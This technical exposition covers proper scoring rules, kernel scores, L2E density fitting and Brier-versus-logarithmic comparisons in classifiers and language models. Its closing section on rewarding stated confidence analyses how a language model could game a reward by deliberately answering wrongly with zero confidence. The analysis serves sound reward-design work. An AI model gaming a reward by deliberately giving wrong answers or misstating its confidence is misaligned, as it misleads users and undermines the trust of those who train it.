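The CRPS and the integrated squared loss both belong to, or border on, a larger family. For classes, the integrated squared loss is the chance that two draws from the forecast coincide, minus twice the chance that one draw coincides with the outcome. A kernel score replaces exact coincidence with a similarity function k, called a kernel:

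L_k(p, y) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, y)].

If k is 1 for identical classes and 0 otherwise, this is the integrated squared loss. If k(x, x′) = −½|x − x′|, it is the CRPS. With Y and Y′ as independent draws from q, the excess loss is

E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)].

The usual condition on k, positive definiteness, ensures that this is never negative, but not that the loss is strictly proper. Gressmann and colleagues point out that a constant kernel gives every forecast the same loss. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ gives the squared error of the forecast's mean, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome, so the loss does not depend on the forecast's spread.

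Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with a symmetric excess loss when forecasts may be point masses. The integrated squared loss for densities also has a symmetric excess loss but is not a kernel score. The theorem does not cover it because it does not allow point masses as forecasts.

Adding random noise turns it into one, as Gressmann and colleagues show. Let Z be noise with density g, independent of everything else. The evaluator adds Z to the outcome, replaces the forecast p with the density p̃ of X + Z, and averages the loss over the noise. The steps are:

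1. The smoothed forecast is p̃(t) = E[g(t − X)], the average of noise densities centred on draws from p.
2. Its squared norm is E[k(X, X′)], where k(x, x′) = ∫ g(t − x) g(t − x′) dt.
3. The noisy outcome y + Z has density g(t − y), so the average of p̃ at that outcome is ∫ p̃(t) g(t − y) dt = E[k(X, y)].
4. The average loss is therefore E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, y)], a kernel score.

For normal noise with standard deviation s, the kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(4s²))/(2s√π). It is high when x and x′ are within a few multiples of s and close to zero when they are far apart. The resulting score is strictly proper, because adding normal noise to two different distributions leaves them different.

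The evaluator has to add noise to both the forecast and the outcome, because the loss is no longer proper if she smooths only the forecast. For example, a forecaster may believe that the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and know that the evaluator will add noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the forecast alone. He then does best to state a standard deviation of 0.87, which the smoothing raises to 1.

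### Samples and point masses

Many forecasts are lists of sampled values, such as the runs of a weather model or draws from a Bayesian posterior. A list has no density, so the integrated squared loss is undefined, but a kernel score can be computed from averages over the list. With m draws x_1, …, x_m, the score is the average of k(x_i, x_j) over pairs of different draws, minus twice the average of k(x_i, y). It is an unbiased estimate of the score of the distribution that produced the draws. The number of pairs grows with the square of m, but Waghmare and Ziegel give a formula for the CRPS that takes little more time than sorting the list.

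Noise also deals with outcomes that repeat an exact value, such as zero rainfall. A forecaster can state a point mass at zero, and she can no longer gain without limit by narrowing a spike, because the noise gives every spike a width of at least s.

The drawback is that someone has to choose s, and Gressmann and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. The choice can determine the ranking, as it does for the wide and narrow forecasts of a standard normal distribution.

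| Standard deviation of the noise | Excess loss of N(0, 4) | Excess loss of N(0, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

With little noise, the ranking matches that of the integrated squared loss, and with more noise it matches that of the CRPS. The evaluator must also rescale the noise when she changes the unit. If she switches from metres to centimetres but leaves the noise level s at 0.5, the ranking may change.

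When a distribution has point masses, s also determines how much they affect the score. If a forecaster misstates the chance of a dry day by 0.1, the point mass at zero adds about 0.0028/s to her excess loss, which is 0.0028 for noise of 1 mm and 0.28 for noise of 0.01 mm. The excess loss from a given smooth error in the distribution of rainy amounts levels off as s shrinks, so with very little noise the score depends almost entirely on the point masses.

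When the special values are known in advance, Gressmann and colleagues suggest splitting the forecast instead. The evaluator scores the chance of a dry day as a two-class forecast, and scores the density of the amount only on days when it rains. If both scores are strictly proper, so is their weighted sum for any positive weights. With the logarithmic loss, equal weights are a natural choice, because the loss for the whole forecast is the sum of the losses for its parts. The integrated squared loss has no such natural choice, because switching from millimetres to centimetres makes the density part ten times as large.

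### Three weightings of the same difference

Fourier analysis shows how the integrated squared loss, the CRPS and the version with noise are related. The characteristic function of a distribution, f_p(t) = E[cos(tX)] + i E[sin(tX)], describes it by waves of every frequency t. Low frequencies capture broad features such as location and overall spread, and high frequencies capture fine detail such as narrow spikes. All three excess losses have the form

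(1/2π) ∫ w(t) |f_p(t) − f_q(t)|² dt,

and differ only in the weight w(t).

| Score | Weight w(t) | Effect of multiplying the variable by c |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated squared loss | 1 | divided by c |
| CRPS | 1/t² | multiplied by c |
| Integrated squared loss with normal noise | exp(−s²t²) | depends on s |

Integrating a wave of frequency t divides its height by t, so moving from densities to cumulative distributions divides the squared difference at that frequency by t². Adding normal noise with standard deviation s multiplies every characteristic function by exp(−s²t²/2), so it multiplies the squared difference by exp(−s²t²), the weight in the last row.

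The weights determine how much fine detail matters. In the example of the uniform distribution on [0, 2], forecast A is too high on one half of [0, 1] and too low on the other. Suppose it instead alternated between too high and too low over the four quarters of [0, 1], with errors of the same size. Its squared distance would remain 0.04 and its Kullback-Leibler divergence 0.044, but its excess CRPS would fall to a quarter of its value, from 0.0033 to 0.0008. The excess CRPS would fall because the errors would cancel over shorter distances, which does not affect a loss that compares densities point by point.

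With equal weights, the integral is infinite for a point mass because its characteristic function has size 1 at every frequency. The weights 1/t² and exp(−s²t²) both fall fast enough at high frequencies to prevent this. At low frequencies, 1/t² becomes very large, which is why the CRPS requires finite means.

Waghmare and Ziegel give a general result of this kind for kernel scores that do not change when forecast and outcome shift together. Each score's excess loss is a weighted squared difference between characteristic functions, possibly with an added term for the squared difference between the means. Up to a constant factor, the CRPS is the only one of these scores on the real line that scales in proportion to the unit of measurement. The energy distance is the corresponding measure for several variables. According to *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020), no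 other continuous weight gives a distance that both scales with the unit and stays the same when the axes rotate.

A weight of 1/|t|, halfway between those of the integrated squared loss and the CRPS, would make the excess loss independent of the unit, so the wide and narrow forecasts would have the same excess loss. But the loss would be infinite for point masses, because this weight falls too slowly at high frequencies.

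## Fitting density models by minimising the loss

Statisticians also use scoring rules to build forecasts, by choosing the density with the lowest mean loss on the observations. With the logarithmic loss, this is maximum likelihood. With the integrated squared loss, it gives least-squares cross-validation, L2E and the conditional density loss, three methods that researchers developed under separate names. All three rely on the fact that the expected loss equals the squared distance ‖p − q‖² minus a term that does not depend on the model.

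### Choosing a bandwidth

A kernel density estimate places a small normal curve on each observation and averages the curves. For observations y_1, …, y_n it is

p_h(t) = (1/n) Σ φ_h(t − y_i),

where φ_h is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation h, called the bandwidth. If h is too small, the estimate is a row of spikes. If it is too large, real features disappear.

Choosing h to minimise the mean loss on the same observations does not work. As h shrinks, the squared norm grows like 0.28/(nh), but each observation's own curve lowers the loss by about 0.80/(nh), so the loss falls without limit. The remedy is to leave out each observation when computing the density at that point. Rudemo (1982), in *Empirical choice of histograms and kernel density estimators*, and A. W. Bowman in 1984 proposed choosing the h that minimises

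(1/n) Σ ‖p_h,−i‖² − (2/n) Σ p_h,−i(y_i),

where p_h,−i is the estimate from all observations except y_i. This is the average of L(p_h,−i, y_i), the integrated squared loss of n forecasts that each had no access to their own outcome. According to Sheather (2004), in *Density Estimation*, most authors replace the first term with ‖p_h‖², which is simpler and makes little difference. The expected value of that version is the average squared distance between p_h and q, minus ‖q‖². The method is therefore also called unbiased cross-validation.

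The same procedure with the logarithmic loss is very sensitive to isolated observations. Suppose 499 observations come from a standard normal distribution and one more lies 10 units beyond the nearest of them. With h = 0.3, a sensible value for the 499, the isolated point alone adds about 1.1 to the mean logarithmic loss. The best bandwidth under that loss is about 0.95, three times too wide for the other observations. Under the integrated squared loss, the isolated point has an estimated density near zero at either bandwidth and hardly affects the choice. Hall (1983), in *Large Sample Optimality of Least Squares Cross-Validation in Density Estimation*, proved that the squared distance of the estimate chosen under this loss approaches the smallest that any bandwidth could give. The proof requires conditions on the tails that are only slightly stronger than a finite variance.

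### Why the bandwidth varies so much

Hall's result is for large samples, and least-squares cross-validation can do badly on samples of ordinary size. Sheather drew 500 observations from a standard normal distribution, for which the best bandwidth on average is 0.315. Cross-validation gave a bandwidth of 0.059, which produced a density estimate with many false peaks. A method that Sheather had developed with Jones, which estimates the curvature of the density and inserts the result into a formula for the best bandwidth, gave 0.277.

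| Bandwidth | Average squared distance from the truth, 500 observations |
|---|---|
| 0.315, the best | 0.0017 |
| 0.277, Sheather and Jones | 0.0018 |
| 0.059, least-squares cross-validation | 0.0090 |

The differences in this table are small compared with the noise in the criterion, which has a standard deviation of about 0.01 for 500 standard normal observations. Most of this noise is the same at every bandwidth and cancels in comparisons, but enough remains to move the minimising bandwidth a long way.

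The relative error of the bandwidth shrinks only as n^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. Sheather reports that no method can improve on this rate if the target is the best bandwidth for the particular sample. Hall's result still holds because the squared distance is nearly flat around its minimum, so a moderate error in h increases it only slightly. For the bandwidth that is best on average, the error of the Sheather–Jones method shrinks as n^(−5/14), and halving it takes about seven times as much data. However, that method assumes a smoother density and tends to smooth too much when the curvature varies widely. Sheather considers wide applicability the main advantage of cross-validation. He also advises plotting the criterion because it can have several local minima, although in his example the minimum at 0.059 was unambiguous.

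Repeated values cause a more serious failure. With a normal kernel, the criterion falls without limit as h goes to zero if the number of tied pairs exceeds about 27% of n (137 pairs for 500 observations). Rounding 500 standard normal observations to two decimals produces about 350 tied pairs on average, so minimising the criterion gives a bandwidth of zero. Rounding to three decimals produces about 35, too few to cause this failure. Devroye and Lugosi (2004) note that cross-validation can also fail when the density has large peaks and is not square-integrable, so badly that the estimate does not approach the truth even with unlimited data.

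### Fitting a parametric model

When the model has a fixed form with a few parameters θ, the criterion is simply the mean loss,

‖p_θ‖² − (2/n) Σ p_θ(y_i).

David Scott studied this estimator in 2001 and called it L2E, after L2, the mathematical name for the squared distance. It usually doesn't require leaving out observations, because a model with few parameters cannot put a separate spike on each observation. *Robust Multiple Regression* (2021) contrasts L2E with estimators based on other distances, such as the Hellinger distance. Those estimators often need a preliminary kernel estimate of q, which requires a bandwidth, and almost always need numerical integration. Dawid and colleagues point out that every estimator based on a proper score avoids the preliminary estimate.

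The simplest case is a normal density with known standard deviation s and unknown mean m. Its squared norm, 1/(2s√π), does not depend on m, so minimising the loss means maximising Σ φ_s(y_i − m). This sum is n times the height at m of a kernel density estimate with bandwidth s. The L2E estimate of the mean is therefore the highest point of that kernel estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

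Σ w_i (y_i − m) = 0, with w_i = exp(−(y_i − m)²/(2s²)),

so m is a weighted average of the observations. Each weight is proportional to the density that the fitted model gives to that observation. Maximum likelihood gives every observation the same weight, which makes m the sample mean.

An observation's influence on the estimate is its weight times its distance from m. This influence is greatest at one standard deviation from m and declines beyond that. The weight is 0.011 at three standard deviations and about four millionths at five. In the next table, s = 1 and a sixth observation is added to five at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

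| Sixth observation | Sample mean | L2E estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.00 |

A nearby observation moves the L2E estimate more than it moves the mean, but a distant one barely moves the L2E estimate. When the sixth observation is at 10, the criterion has a local minimum near 10, so an optimiser that starts there can stop at that minimum instead of the global one.

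### The price of robustness

If the data really are normal, giving less weight to distant observations wastes information. Write u = (y − m)/s, which is standard normal at the true m, and g(u) = u exp(−u²/2) for the pull of one observation. Dawid and colleagues give the general formula for the variance of such an estimator in large samples. Here it reduces to (s²/n) × J/K², where J is the average of g(u)² and K is the average slope of g:

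J = E[u² exp(−u²)] = 3^(−3/2) ≈ 0.192

K = E[(1 − u²) exp(−u²/2)] = 2^(−3/2) ≈ 0.354

J/K² = 8/3^(3/2) = (4/3)^(3/2) ≈ 1.54.

The sample mean has variance s²/n, so L2E has 1.54 times the variance of maximum likelihood and needs 54% more data for the same precision. Its efficiency is therefore 65%. The same calculation for the standard deviation gives an efficiency of 54%.

Whether L2E is worth using depends on how likely outliers are. In a sample of 100, a single observation more than about 7.5 standard deviations from the true mean gives the sample mean a larger mean squared error than L2E.

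A compromise is available. In 1998 Basu and co-workers introduced the density power divergence, which Dawid and colleagues identify as the excess loss of another proper score. In the notation used here, the loss is

∫ p(x)^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) p(y)^α.

The density power divergence loss equals the integrated squared loss when α = 1 and approaches the logarithmic loss, apart from a constant, as α approaches 0. When it is used to estimate a normal mean, each observation's weight is proportional to its density raised to the power α, and the estimator's variance is (1 + α)³/(1 + 2α)^(3/2) times that of maximum likelihood.

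| α | Weight at 3 standard deviations | Weight at 5 | Efficiency for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.044 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.0019 | 84% |
| 1 (integrated squared loss) | 0.011 | 0.000004 | 65% |

An α of 0.25 removes most of the influence of an observation at five standard deviations and reduces efficiency by only 6%. On these figures, the integrated squared loss is a rather extreme choice for a single normal density. Its advantage is that it is easier to compute for a mixture of normal densities, because the integral of p^(1+α) then has a simple formula when α is a whole number but not when α is a fraction such as 0.25.

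Robustness can also be a disadvantage when extreme observations matter to the quantity being estimated. If the observations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the model is a normal density with standard deviation 1, maximum likelihood gives the correct mean of 1. L2E gives about 0.70, because the exponential density is highest near zero and the long tail has little weight in the fit. This makes L2E unsuitable for an insurer who wants the average claim, since the few large claims are a real part of that average.

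### Estimating how much of the data fits

The squared distance remains meaningful when the model's total probability is not 1. Scott used this to fit a partial density, w times a normal density, with w as an extra parameter. The criterion becomes

w²/(2s√π) − (2w/n) Σ φ_s(y_i − m).

For given m and s, the w that minimises the loss is the average height of the normal density at the observations, divided by the average height expected if all the observations came from that density. Maximum likelihood cannot estimate w this way, because raising w always raises the likelihood.

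*Robust Multiple Regression* illustrates this with 10,000 draws from a mixture. Three quarters come from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the rest from two narrower ones centred on 1 and 9. Maximum likelihood fits a single normal density with a standard deviation of about 2.2. L2E locates the central group, but its standard deviation is a third too large because the fitted curve must have area 1. When w is also estimated, the standard deviation is only 3% too large, and the estimate of w is 0.759.

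The same method works for regression, with the normal density describing the residuals. In a data set of 47 stars, four bright giants give the least-squares line a slope of the wrong sign. The partial fit corrects the slope and estimates w as 0.919, which implies 3.8 outliers. For house prices in 506 districts of Boston, w is 0.845, which is harder to interpret. The method counts any residuals that do not fit a normal curve as outliers, so 15% of the districts may be unusual, or the residuals may have long tails. *Robust Multiple Regression* acknowledges that the interpretation depends critically on the normal shape.

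### Densities that depend on features

In astronomy, the loss has become a standard way to compare estimates of galaxy redshifts. A galaxy's redshift is the stretching of its light, which indicates its distance. Astronomers can measure it precisely from a spectrum, but this is slow. *Conditional Density Estimation Tools in Python and R* (Dalmasso, Pospisil and colleagues, 2019) reports that at least 99% of catalogued galaxies have only photometry, which is brightness measured through a few colour filters. Galaxies at very different redshifts can have the same colours. If a galaxy's colours fit a redshift of either 0.3 or 2.5, the average of 1.4 fits neither, so astronomers want a whole density over redshift instead of a single estimate.

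Let x be the colours and other features of a galaxy, y its redshift, and p(y|x) the estimated density. The conditional density loss is

∫∫ (p(y|x) − q(y|x))² dy dP(x),

where P is the distribution of the features. Astronomers estimate it, up to a constant, from n test galaxies with known redshifts:

(1/n) Σ ∫ p(y|x_i)² dy − (2/n) Σ p(y_i|x_i).

This is the mean integrated squared loss. Because of the unknown constant, it can be used to rank methods but not to tell how good the best one is. Dalmasso and colleagues therefore combine it with calibration checks. Those checks are not enough on their own, because a method that gives every galaxy the overall distribution of redshifts would pass them.

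Izbicki and Lee (2017), in *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation*, estimate such densities with a method called FlexCode. They write the density as a sum of fixed functions b_1, b_2, …, such as sine and cosine waves, with coefficients that depend on the features:

p(y|x) = Σ c_j(x) b_j(y).

The functions are orthonormal, which means that the integral of b_j b_k is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The squared norm is then the sum of the squared coefficients, and completing the square for each coefficient gives

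L = Σ c_j(x)² − 2 Σ c_j(x) b_j(y) = Σ (c_j(x) − b_j(y))² − Σ b_j(y)².

The last sum does not depend on the model, so minimising the integrated squared loss is the same as predicting each b_j(y) from x by least squares, and any regression method can be used. The estimated density can be negative in places or have an area other than 1, so Izbicki and Lee correct the final estimate.

They compared several versions on 5,028 simulated galaxy clusters, where the task was to estimate the logarithm of a cluster's mass from the velocities of its galaxies.

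| Method | Estimated loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Functional kernel estimate | −0.98 | 0.02 |
| FlexCode, nearest neighbours | −1.60 | 0.05 |
| FlexCode, spectral series | −1.86 | 0.04 |
| FlexCode, support distribution machine | −2.46 | 0.09 |
| The same, with wavelets instead of waves | −2.71 | 0.09 |

The difference between the first and last rows suggests that the kernel estimate's average squared distance from the true density is at least 1.73. For scale, a correct normal density has an expected loss of −0.98 if its standard deviation is 0.29 in the units of the scored variable, and −2.71 if it is 0.10.

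The last two methods have similar losses, but the one with the slightly higher loss gives better single predictions. Izbicki and Lee also used the highest point of each density as a single prediction of the mass. For 68% of clusters, the wavelet version was within 17% of the true mass and the version with waves was within 15%, compared with 24% for an existing regression method.

FlexCode has also been tested for the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, a project to photograph billions of galaxies. Dalmasso and colleagues report that a version based on boosted regression trees was among the strongest of about a dozen programs on simulated data. This version describes each density with 35 coefficients, well within the roughly 100 numbers that the survey has reserved for each galaxy's redshift.

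Other programs use the loss in the fitting itself. Dalmasso and colleagues describe a random forest that divides the data where doing so most reduces the loss, and a neural network that learns all the coefficients together. They caution that this loss is harder to estimate than squared error. With many irrelevant features, the forest may fail to divide the data meaningfully, and it can be better to grow the trees for ordinary regression and use the density loss only afterwards.

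Narrow densities contribute most to any average of this loss, so the average over a survey depends mostly on galaxies whose colours determine their redshift closely. A method can therefore rank well even if it handles the ambiguous galaxies badly.

### When the squared norm is cheap

The cost of computing the loss depends mainly on the squared norm. For a mixture of normal densities it has an exact formula in any number of dimensions, because

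∫ φ(x; m_1, S_1) φ(x; m_2, S_2) dx = φ(0; m_1 − m_2, S_1 + S_2),

where φ(x; m, S) is the normal density with mean m and covariance matrix S. A mixture of 10 components has 55 distinct pairs, which a computer handles instantly. A kernel estimate from 500 observations has 125,250, and the number grows with the square of the sample size. For a histogram, the squared norm is a sum over the bins, and for a basis expansion it is a sum over the coefficients. For any other density of a single variable, numerical integration on a grid is usually enough.

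Minimising the loss can fail for a mixture, even though the loss is easy to compute. If a component has a weight below about 2.8/n, the loss falls without limit as that component shrinks onto a single observation. Maximum likelihood has the same problem with a component of any weight, so both methods need a lower limit on the component widths.

### High dimensions

Grids become useless as the number of dimensions grows, since 100 points along each of 10 axes make 10^20 points. A modeller who can draw samples from p can instead estimate ‖p‖² by averaging p(X) over the draws. For a standard normal density in 10 dimensions, about 300 draws estimate it to within 10%. In 100 dimensions it takes about 180 million, because p(X) varies much more from draw to draw relative to its average.

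L2E also becomes very inefficient in high dimensions, even when the squared norm is computed exactly. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution, the variance of the L2E estimate is (4/3)^(d/2 + 1) times that of maximum likelihood.

| Dimensions | Efficiency of L2E for the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.06% |

In 50 dimensions a typical observation lies about seven standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in many directions add up. Such an observation gets very little weight in the fit, so the estimate depends on the few that fall nearer the centre. A smaller α avoids most of this loss of efficiency. With α = 0.1, the efficiency in 10 dimensions is about 95%. Regression also avoids the problem, because its density describes a single residual however many features the model has.

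### Unnormalised models and models without a density

Some models specify a density only up to a constant, as p(y) = exp(η(y))/c, where η may be a neural network and c is the integral of exp(η). Maximum likelihood requires c, which is often too hard to compute. The integrated squared loss requires both c and the integral of exp(2η), so it is even harder to compute. Waghmare and Ziegel recommend the Hyvärinen score for these models because it does not require c. They credit it with part of the recent progress in diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video.

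Other models turn random noise into simulated outcomes, so a modeller can draw from them but cannot evaluate p(y). Waghmare and Ziegel describe kernel scores, which need only draws, as a practical way to fit these models. Researchers have used kernel scores to correct weather forecasts and to train generative networks without the unstable adversarial training of two networks that an earlier method required. With a normal kernel, minimising the kernel score amounts to minimising the integrated squared loss with added noise.

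Waghmare and Ziegel call maximum likelihood the most popular way to estimate distributions and attribute much of its success to its simple formulas for standard families and its high efficiency in large samples. Other strictly proper scores give different estimates in finite samples. They add that researchers have designed many scores to detect particular faults in forecasts, but few people have used them for fitting.

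## Brier and logarithmic scores in classifiers, language models and forecasting contests

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both easy to compute for discrete outcomes, so researchers can apply them to the same forecasts or train the same model with each. In some of these comparisons the choice of score makes almost no difference, while in others it leads a model to stop answering questions.

### Ranking earthquake forecasts

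Seismologists often divide a region into cells and forecast the probability of at least one strong earthquake in each. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) tested how well different scores distinguish the better of two such forecasts from the worse. They treated a real five-year forecast for 8,993 cells in Italy as the truth and made worse forecasts by multiplying all its probabilities by a constant.

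The two scores can rank these forecasts in opposite orders. A forecast that gives each cell a thousandth of its true probability has a better expected Brier score than one that gives each cell four times its true probability, but a worse expected logarithmic score. If the true probability in a cell is r, the errors are 0.999r and 3r, so the second forecast's excess Brier score is about nine times the first's. When r is small, the excess logarithmic losses are about 5.9r for the first forecast and 1.6r for the second. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for alarm systems, where overconfidence may put lives at risk, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

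The choice of score hardly matters when the forecasts are closer together. In a simpler test, one forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and the other gives each a 1 in 3,000 chance. Both scores then depend only on how many cells have an earthquake. The higher forecast scores better above 6.07 such cells under the logarithmic score and above 6.67 under the Brier score. Because the count is a whole number, the same forecast always scores better under both.

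The choice of score matters only if the evaluator requires the 95% confidence interval for the score difference to exclude zero. The evaluator then needs at least 12 cells to declare the higher forecast better under the logarithmic score, and at least 13 under the Brier score. If the higher forecast is correct, the chance of reaching 12 is 30% and the chance of reaching 13 is 21%. If the lower forecast is correct, the evaluator has about a 15% chance of identifying it under either score. Five years of data on 10,000 cells would therefore usually not be enough to show which forecast is better under either score.

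### Inflation forecasts in bins

Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, evaluated forecasts of UK inflation from a quarterly Bank of England survey. The respondents, mostly financial institutions, universities and consultancies, divide their probability among several ranges of inflation, usually six. Some respondents gave zero probability to the range in which inflation fell, which made their logarithmic loss infinite. Boero and colleagues rejected replacing the infinite loss with a large number, because the ranking would then depend on the number chosen. The Brier score stays finite in such cases, so it could rank respondents whom the logarithmic score could not.

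They nevertheless prefer the ranked probability score, the binned version of the CRPS, because the Brier and logarithmic scores do not depend on the order of the ranges. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.3 to the lowest of four ranges, 0.5 to another and 0.1 to each of the remaining two, and inflation falls in the lowest. Her Brier score is 0.76 and her logarithmic loss 1.20, whether the 0.5 was on the next range up or on the highest. The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, and it is 0.54 if the 0.5 was on the next range up and 1.10 if it was on the highest.

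Missing answers are another problem, since respondents who skip different quarters face different outcomes. Part of the mean Brier score depends only on how much the outcomes varied over the quarters a respondent answered. Boero and colleagues replace this part with its value over all quarters, and do the same for the ranked probability score. The adjustment corrects for how much the outcomes varied but not for how hard they were to predict, so respondents who skip the hardest quarters may still improve their score.

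### The gradient through a softmax

The two scores also differ as training losses. A classifier usually computes a number z_j for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Training changes each z_j in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the slope of the loss. Raising z_y, the number for the class that occurred, raises p(y) at the rate p(y)(1 − p(y)) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_j p(y). The slopes with respect to z_y are therefore

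logarithmic loss: −(1/p(y)) × p(y)(1 − p(y)) = −(1 − p(y))

Brier score: −2p(y) × [1 − 2p(y) + ‖p‖²] = −2p(y) B(p, y).

The softmax contributes a factor p(y) to both slopes. The logarithmic loss has a factor 1/p(y) that cancels it, but the Brier score does not, so the Brier slope vanishes as p(y) approaches zero, even though the score is then close to its worst value. The next table gives the size of the slope for two classes.

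| Probability of the class that occurred | Logarithmic loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |

In the last row, the model is confidently wrong, and the logarithmic loss pushes it towards the right answer 2,500 times as hard as the Brier score does. The Brier score's weak push is an advantage if the label is a mistake, for the same reason that L2E ignores outliers, but if the label is correct, the model may take a very long time to correct its prediction.

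This matters less for a model that starts with reasonable probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers, one with each loss, to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Both started from the same pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows their Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Training questions | Test questions | Trained with logarithmic loss | Trained with Brier score |
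|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Same kind | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge | Other kinds | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | Other kinds | 0.34 | 0.28 |

On familiar questions, training with the Brier score did not improve the Brier score. On unfamiliar questions, each loss did better once, so the results give no general reason to prefer either loss.

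### Language models trained with the Brier score

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. At the start of training it gives every token a tiny probability, so the Brier slope is small even though the model is not confident in any token. With 32,000 equally probable tokens, the slope for the correct one is about 0.00006 under the Brier score and almost 1 under the logarithmic loss. Optimisers that rescale gradients can compensate for a slope that is small everywhere, but not for differences in slope between examples.

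In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained translation and summarisation models with the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The squared norm over all possible texts has too many terms to compute, so they scored each token separately and added the results. Among models trained from scratch, those using the logarithmic score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three data sets, while those using the Brier score were slowest and worst. They suggest that the logarithmic score's larger early gradients helped. They also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the logarithmic score, which may have put the other two at a disadvantage.

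The Brier score did better when used in a second stage of training. Shao and colleagues took models already trained with the logarithmic score and continued training them with either the Brier or the logarithmic score. The table gives BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, where higher is better. The LLaMA rows are averages over four translation tasks.

| Model | Logarithmic score throughout | Brier score in the second stage |
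|---|---|---|
| Translation model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Translation model, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 |

On these tasks, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with the Brier score slightly outperformed the 13-billion-parameter one trained with the logarithmic score. However, better translations do not imply better probabilities. In Shao and colleagues' English-to-German model, the Brier score and BLEU improved during the second stage, but the logarithmic score got much worse. BLEU measures the quality of a single translation, so it hardly tests the probabilities of unlikely words.

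The Brier score also proved too weak to enforce label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to give every class a little probability. With 100 classes, the target might be 0.901 for the correct class and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that instead assigns probability 1 to the correct class has an excess Brier score of only 0.0099, the squared distance from the target, but an infinite logarithmic loss. On ten smaller translation tasks, models trained with smoothing averaged 33.9 BLEU, and a second stage of training with the smoothed Brier score left them at 33.8. Adding a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability fell below the target's minimum raised the average to 34.5.

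### A language-model metric built on two draws

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses the two-draw estimate of the Brier score to define BrierLM, a metric for language models that can generate text but whose probabilities for that text are unavailable. Each run of n tokens counts as a single outcome. BrierLM, for which higher values are better, is 100 times the geometric mean of the average scores for runs of one, two, three and four tokens.

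*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* checks its Brier-based metric against the logarithmic loss on ordinary language models at different stages of training. The correlation was −0.966 and the rank correlation was −0.991, so switching scores seldom changed the order. This is a fairly easy test, because models early and late in training differ greatly in quality. Two finished models of similar quality would be harder to rank, and the Brier score gives little weight to how well they predict rare words.

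Long runs also make the estimate noisy. If a model gives each of the next four tokens a probability of 0.4, a sampled run matches the real one only 2.6% of the time. The paper calls the method unbiased, which is true of the average for each run length but not of the geometric mean of those averages. The geometric mean also requires all four averages to be positive, and they may not be if the model is poor or the sample is small.

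### Rewarding a model for its stated confidence

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to answer questions and receives a reward for each attempt. If only correct answers earn a reward, a guess is never worse than admitting ignorance, and a model has no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues therefore asked the model for both an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and used the reward

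correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. It covers only whether the chosen answer is correct, because listing and scoring every possible answer would be impractical.

A reward based on the Brier score alone would fail, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer to every question with zero confidence. The reward also needs a term for correctness that outweighs any gain from answering wrongly. If an answer has a chance s of being correct and the model states c = s, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s². This rises with s, so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its confidence honestly. The next table compares this reward with two others. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0 under all three.

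| Chance of being correct | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness minus logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic loss, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being correct is below about 65%. With twice the Brier score, the threshold is 50%. Brier's original two-class formula counts the squared error twice, so using it here would create this incentive. Multiplying a proper score by a constant is harmless when the score is the whole reward, but not when it is only one part.

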